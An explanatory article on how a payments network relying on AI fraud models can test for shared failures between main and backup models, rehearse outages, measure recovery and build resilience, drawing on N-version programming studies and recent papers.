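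Most of the missing data concern suppliers' own suppliers. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* gives three reasons why a customer may not learn of risks further up the supply chain. A supplier may keep the risks confidential, may not know it has created them, or may sell a product that is risky only when combined with another company's.

Contracts can help identify the AI models and cloud services that a firm's suppliers rely on. The UK's Financial Conduct Authority already expects firms that outsource work to make sure suppliers disclose developments that could materially affect the service. Regulators could add a duty to disclose these underlying models and clouds.

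In the example, the map shows that the two models run in different clouds, which is good. But the software that staff use to review held payments also runs on the main model, so one outage would stop both the automatic check and the human one. Three large banks use the same main model and backup as the network.

### Testing whether the backup makes the same mistakes

The network next gives both models 5,000 past payments that turned out to be fraudulent. The main model misses 500 and the backup misses 600. If their misses were independent, the number of frauds that both miss would be about

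500 × 600 / 5,000 = 60

*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) uses this calculation to compare AI-written programs, with a second formula for how far chance can move the result. In the fraud example, chance would rarely move it by more than about 14 frauds. The two models actually miss 300 of the same frauds. When the main model misses a fraud, the backup catches it only 40% of the time, compared with 88% if the misses were independent.

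If most of the shared misses are frauds that any model would find hard to spot, a third model won't help much.

The network could run this test itself, though an outside laboratory could more easily keep the cases secret from the developers, who might otherwise train on them. The data will probably be least complete for genuine payments that a model wrongly stops. Victims usually report stolen money, but a customer whose payment fails may just pay another way, and nobody records an error.

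### Why separate suppliers can share mistakes

Engineers tried to get independent failures from separate suppliers long before language models existed. In N-version programming, several teams write the same program separately, and a computer runs all the versions and uses the majority answer. Knight and Leveson's 1986 paper *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* tested whether programs written independently also fail independently.

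Students at two American universities wrote 27 programs from the same specification. Each program had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor at a possible missile. The students were told not to discuss the work with one another, and each program had to pass 200 tests. Knight and Leveson then ran all the programs on a million more cases.

Individually, the programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and 23 were right more than 99.9% of the time. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 cases, about ten times the roughly 126 expected if they had failed independently at their individual rates. Eight programs failed at once on two cases. A preliminary analysis found that every shared fault occurred at both universities.

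Some parts of the problem were easy to get wrong. For example, a program can check whether three points lie on a straight line by measuring the angle they form, which is either 0 or 180 degrees if they do. More than one programmer forgot the 180-degree case. Knight and Leveson did not think the specification was to blame. They cautioned that their result came from one small program, and that N-version programming could still be useful even if it was less reliable than the theory predicted.

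*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI agents running models from several companies. Of 69 attempts, 48 produced a program that passed the 200 tests. On 429 of a million cases, at least two of these programs failed together. About 115 such cases would be expected if the programs failed independently. The most common mistake, which appeared in programs by different agents and in different programming languages, was to draw a circle through three points instead of the smallest circle that contained them.

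Voting still reduced failures, from an average of 387 cases for single programs to 131 for groups of three. But one very bad program caused more than half of the single-program failures, and two better programs could usually outvote it. Without it, the average for single programs would have been about 173. Voting therefore protected well against one unusually bad program, but much less against a mistake that most of the group shared.

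Nogueira and colleagues found similar limits when they tested 12 models on 224 programming problems. Voting among five programs from a mix of models achieved 44% of the improvement that would have been possible if the programs failed independently, compared with 24% for five programs from the same model. Changing the instructions made almost no difference, even when the new instructions asked for an unconventional solution, so varying the prompt does not replace using different models.

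Their programs also seemed to fail together more often on edge cases, such as the largest permitted input. However, their score for overlapping failures rises with the number of tests, and they ran about twice as many tests on edge cases. That could explain most of the difference.

The choice of second model matters. Pairs of different models ranged from 0.80 to 2.40 on the same score, where 0 means independence. The payments network should test several candidates against its main model before choosing a backup.

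### Rehearsing a bad day

A stress test should cover model outages and model errors separately, because staff will notice an outage at once but may not notice errors.

In the first rehearsal, the network switches off its main model and sends every payment to the backup, which checks them all. Then a regulator repeats the test with the three banks that use the same two models. When all four organisations switch to the backup on the same day, it can check only 6 million of the network's 10 million payments. The network's own test could not have revealed this shortfall. The network also needs data on how much spare capacity each supplier has and how many other customers rely on that capacity.

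In the second rehearsal, testers use a copy of the system and past payments, so no real customers are affected. They change the model's answers so that it holds 1% of payments instead of 0.1%. Staff taking all day to notice, or the only manager who could approve the switch being on holiday, would be bad results. A harder version keeps the number of held payments normal but makes the model hold the wrong ones, which an alarm that only counts held payments would miss.

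UK regulators can already require the critical suppliers they oversee to take part in scenario tests and incident exercises. "Regulating autonomous and agentic AI" reports that Parliament's Treasury Committee recommended AI-specific stress tests by the end of 2026. The paper supports this because authorities designed their financial stability tools around human failures. It argues that when people act alike, they do so deliberately, and that competition and the law discourage this. AI agents with similar training could adopt the same strategy much faster and without any agreement.

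Like AI agents, people can act alike without agreeing to, as savers do in a bank run. But AI agents can act faster, which changes what a test should include. A crisis that lasts minutes rather than weeks leaves no time for a committee to meet. If each bank's agent treats other banks' frozen payments as a sign of fraud and freezes more of its own, testers also have to run the agents together to see how far the freezing spreads.

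### Measuring recovery and collecting incidents

Recovery should count as complete only when staff have dealt with the last affected payment. In the second rehearsal, the faulty model holds 100,000 payments before the network replaces it at the end of the day. Staff can review 20,000 a day, so 80,000 remain. The working model then holds its usual 10,000 a day, so staff can clear only 10,000 old ones a day and need another eight days to finish the backlog. A log of the model's faults would show a one-day incident, even though some people would wait much longer for their wages.

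The network can measure how long staff take to notice a fault, switch models and clear the backlog. The developer knows how long it takes to repair the model. Neither can see how long other customers take to recover, so a regulator has to ask those customers.

A regulator that collected incident reports across organisations would see whether a fault was local or shared. Each report should give the model and version, when the errors began and how many people they affected. The regulator would also need to know how many organisations use each model, since a popular model will produce more reports even if it is no less reliable. If ten organisations report the same error in one week and all use one model, they can switch to another. An error that appears across several models is worse, because switching may not help.

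EU law already requires some incident reports, but organisations have a reason not to monitor closely. "Regulating autonomous and agentic AI" points out that careful monitoring creates evidence of what a company knew, while a company that monitors little can plausibly claim ignorance. Regulators could reduce this problem by treating companies that report promptly more leniently. The UK's data protection regulator already says it takes self-reporting into account when deciding how to respond to a breach.

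### Using a second model

The simplest way to use two models is to hold every payment that either one flags. In the example, the network would miss the 6% of frauds that both models miss, instead of 10%. If half the payments each model flags are also flagged by the other, staff would have 15,000 payments a day to review instead of 10,000.

Safety engineers sometimes run two programs on the same task and stop the system if the results differ, without deciding which program is right. Knight and Leveson describe how the Airbus A310 used two programs to control the movable slats and flaps on its wings. If their outputs differed too much, the system disconnected after a short delay, because the crew could still fly and land safely. In the Gothenburg area, Swedish railways turned signals red when two programs disagreed. This method works only if the programs don't make the same mistake and stopping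 is safe, as it usually is when holding one suspicious payment but not when holding a whole country's wages.

A second model has costs too:

- **Accuracy:** if the network sent half its payments to the backup, a fault in either model would affect fewer people, but the less accurate backup would miss about 20 more frauds a day. Sending it 5% of payments would cost only about two more a day and would still show that the backup works.
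- **Security:** both suppliers would need access to payment data. If each had a 1% chance of a serious breach in a year, using two would roughly double the chance of at least one.
- **Repairs:** engineers would have to check two sets of updates, and a weakness in both models would remain until both developers had fixed it.

Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) notes that N independent versions of a program used to cost about N times as much as one, and that language models have greatly reduced the cost. But developers still have to secure and test each version.

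Diversity can also reduce accuracy overall. In the study by Nogueira and colleagues, groups of five programs from one model gained less from voting than mixed groups did, but were still more reliable overall (0.94 compared with 0.91). This is probably because the strongest models produced more of the programs that passed the initial tests, and so supplied more of the single-model groups.

### Other ways to limit the damage

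A fallback that needs no AI protects against errors that all the models share. The network could use simple rules, such as allowing small payments to people the customer has paid before. If those rules allowed 90% of the 4 million payments that the backup couldn't check, 400,000 would still need a decision, and staff can review only 20,000 a day. The network would have to decide in advance which payments come first, such as wages and hospital supplies. Criminals would learn the rules, so losses would grow the longer the fallback lasted. Staff also need regular practice and a review tool that works without the main model.

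Staged updates let the network find a fault before it affects everyone. If an update first handled 1% of payments and held ten times as many as usual, staff would see about 1,000 held payments a day in that group instead of 100. A fault that affected one payment in a million would appear there only about once every ten days, so staff could easily miss it. Staging also means that when an update closes a security hole, the other 99% of payments stay exposed during the trial.

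A developer can reverse an update quickly only if it has kept the previous version ready. Reversing the update can't recover money that has already gone to a criminal, or repair computers the update has already crashed, as in the CrowdStrike outage.

Switching is easier if the network keeps its instructions, test cases and records in a form that works with either model, though this means giving up features that only one model offers. The network could also pay the backup's developer to reserve capacity, but those computers would sit idle until needed. If everyone picks the same backup, easy switching can move the problem to that model. In the example, a regulator could ask the banks and the network to choose different backups.

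Limits on automated action, like the trading pause in the 2010 flash crash, can interrupt a disturbance and give people time to respond. The payments network could require a person's approval once its model had held 30,000 payments in a day. In the second rehearsal, the faulty model would reach that limit after about seven hours. If staff immediately switched to the backup, about 17,000 payments would remain at the end of the day instead of 80,000.

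A real wave of fraud would also set off the limit, and then holding more payments would be the right response. The limit should therefore alert someone who can decide, not release the payments automatically. "Regulating autonomous and agentic AI" similarly argues that regulation should give human reviewers real-time access to systems' logs, clear routes for raising problems and possibly the power to suspend an AI system. Without a fallback, though, suspending a widely used model would itself cause an outage.

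According to the paper, supervisors will probably need their own AI systems to monitor so much activity. Such a system could have the same blind spots as the models it monitors, so supervisors should test it for overlapping errors too. Another option in the paper is for major AI providers to analyse systemic risks themselves, because they have the expertise. Microsoft, which funded the research, is one of those providers. Providers know their own products best, but they can't see all of their competitors' customers, and they have an interest in the result.

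### Training models that rarely all fail the same person

All of these remedies use existing models. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold, 2026) instead examines whether a developer with only one dataset could train several accurate models that rarely all fail the same person.

Let q be the chance that one round of training produces a model that is wrong about a particular person. If k models each learn from an independent dataset, the chance that all of them are wrong is qᵏ. If q is 10%, three such models have a 0.1% chance of all being wrong, compared with 10% for three copies of one model.

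Training usually involves random choices, such as the model's starting values. Training again on the same data can help when different choices would have led to the right answer, but it mostly can't when the mistake comes from the data.

The main result applies to training methods with an unusual kind of stability. With the random choices fixed, changing the dataset must rarely change the model's answer about the person. Let ρ be the highest chance that two datasets give different answers. Then, for at least a share 1 − √ρ of possible datasets,

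chance that all k models are wrong ≤ (2q + √ρ)ᵏ

For three models, a q of 10% and a ρ of 0.01%, the limit is 0.21³, or about 0.9%, for at least 99% of datasets. That is much lower than 10% but higher than the 0.1% from three separate datasets.

Stability helps to produce variety. The proof separates errors caused by a model's random choices from errors caused by the particular dataset. Since the average error is q, at most a share 2q of the random choices can give the wrong answer more than half the time. On a typical dataset, at most a further share √ρ give an answer other than their usual one. Each model makes fresh random choices, so the chance that every model's choices are bad shrinks with each model added.

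This stability requires a lot of data. The amount grows at least roughly with 1/ρ², so halving ρ takes about four times as much. Cohen and colleagues conclude that a developer who doesn't need stability for another reason should usually collect more data and train each model on a separate part of it.

Sometimes only more data will help. If a training sample includes no one from a group, all the models trained on it may make the same mistake about that group, however many the developer trains. When a group makes up one in 1,000 customers, a random sample of 1,000 records will miss it 37% of the time, and a sample of 5,000 will miss it 0.7% of the time.

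The guarantees cover yes-or-no decisions with one correct answer. They assume that the data are a random sample of the cases the models will handle, and the main theorem also requires q to be below 50%. The paper is theoretical and reports no experiments with language models. Fraud detection fits the assumptions only partly, because criminals change their methods, which makes past payments a poor guide to future ones.

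A shared base model can undo much of the benefit of using several models. If 10% of possible base models had a flaw that made everything built on them wrong about one customer, three models built on the same base would all fail that customer at least 10% of the time. If each had its own independently trained base, that flaw would make all three fail only 0.1% of the time. Before paying for a second fraud model, the network should ask whether it shares a base model with the first.

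### Preparing society for failures

Even a well-prepared payments network will sometimes fail, and the harm then depends on things its operator doesn't control, such as whether shops accept cash and whether employers can pay wages another way. These are part of societal resilience, a society's ability to withstand a failure, keep essential services going and recover. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) describes resilience as the ability to keep adapting to AI through a repeated cycle, and contrasts this with efforts to find dangerous capabilities and control how developers build and release them.

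One argument for resilience is that the social effects of AI are hard to predict, and resources such as cash and trained staff are useful in many kinds of failure, including ones that nobody predicted. A guide in the newsletter AI as Normal Technology gives the example of a 2021 essay by Daniel Kokotajlo about what 2026 would look like. Its predictions about the technology were remarkably accurate, but its predictions about society were mostly in the wrong direction, as Kokotajlo later acknowledged.

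In their November 2026 essay "The missing quadrant in responses to AI", Kapoor and colleagues make a related case for protection that doesn't depend only on aligning models or restricting access to them, because they expect very capable models to remain widely available. They also criticise people who treat existing institutions as fixed. For example, if clinical trials would delay AI-designed medicines, they want researchers to ask how to improve the trials. Similarly, a payments regulator could ask how to approve a tested backup within hours instead of months.

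Kapoor and colleagues have founded a non-profit research organisation, STABL, which plans to measure AI's benefits and harms and propose ways to improve resilience. Their essay sets out an agenda, so it gives reasons to invest in resilience but little evidence about which measures work best.

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has funded research on systemic safety. According to UK AISI's *20 Systemic Safety Grant Awardees Announced*, 20 projects received up to £200,000 each to study how to protect critical infrastructure and systems such as healthcare, transport and financial markets. The whole scheme is worth £8.5 million, according to Digital Watch's *AI safety institute launches £8.5 million initiative to enhance systemic safety research*. UK AISI's *Advancing the field of systemic AI safety* lists monitoring and information sharing among the possible measures, and the assessment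 of the payments network would also need both.

The scheme covers much more than shared dependence. The UK government's *Research programme to ensure UK economy uses AI to grow safely* emphasises deepfakes, misinformation and cyberattacks. AISI also has a £5 million Challenge Fund for research on subjects that include protecting critical systems from failure, according to Government Technology's *New Challenge Fund launched for AI security research*.

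The first 20 grants totalled at most £4 million, which could pay for better ways to map dependencies and design stress tests. A joint drill for the payments network, the banks and their suppliers would also need hundreds of staff hours and a regulator with the authority to make them all take part on the same day.
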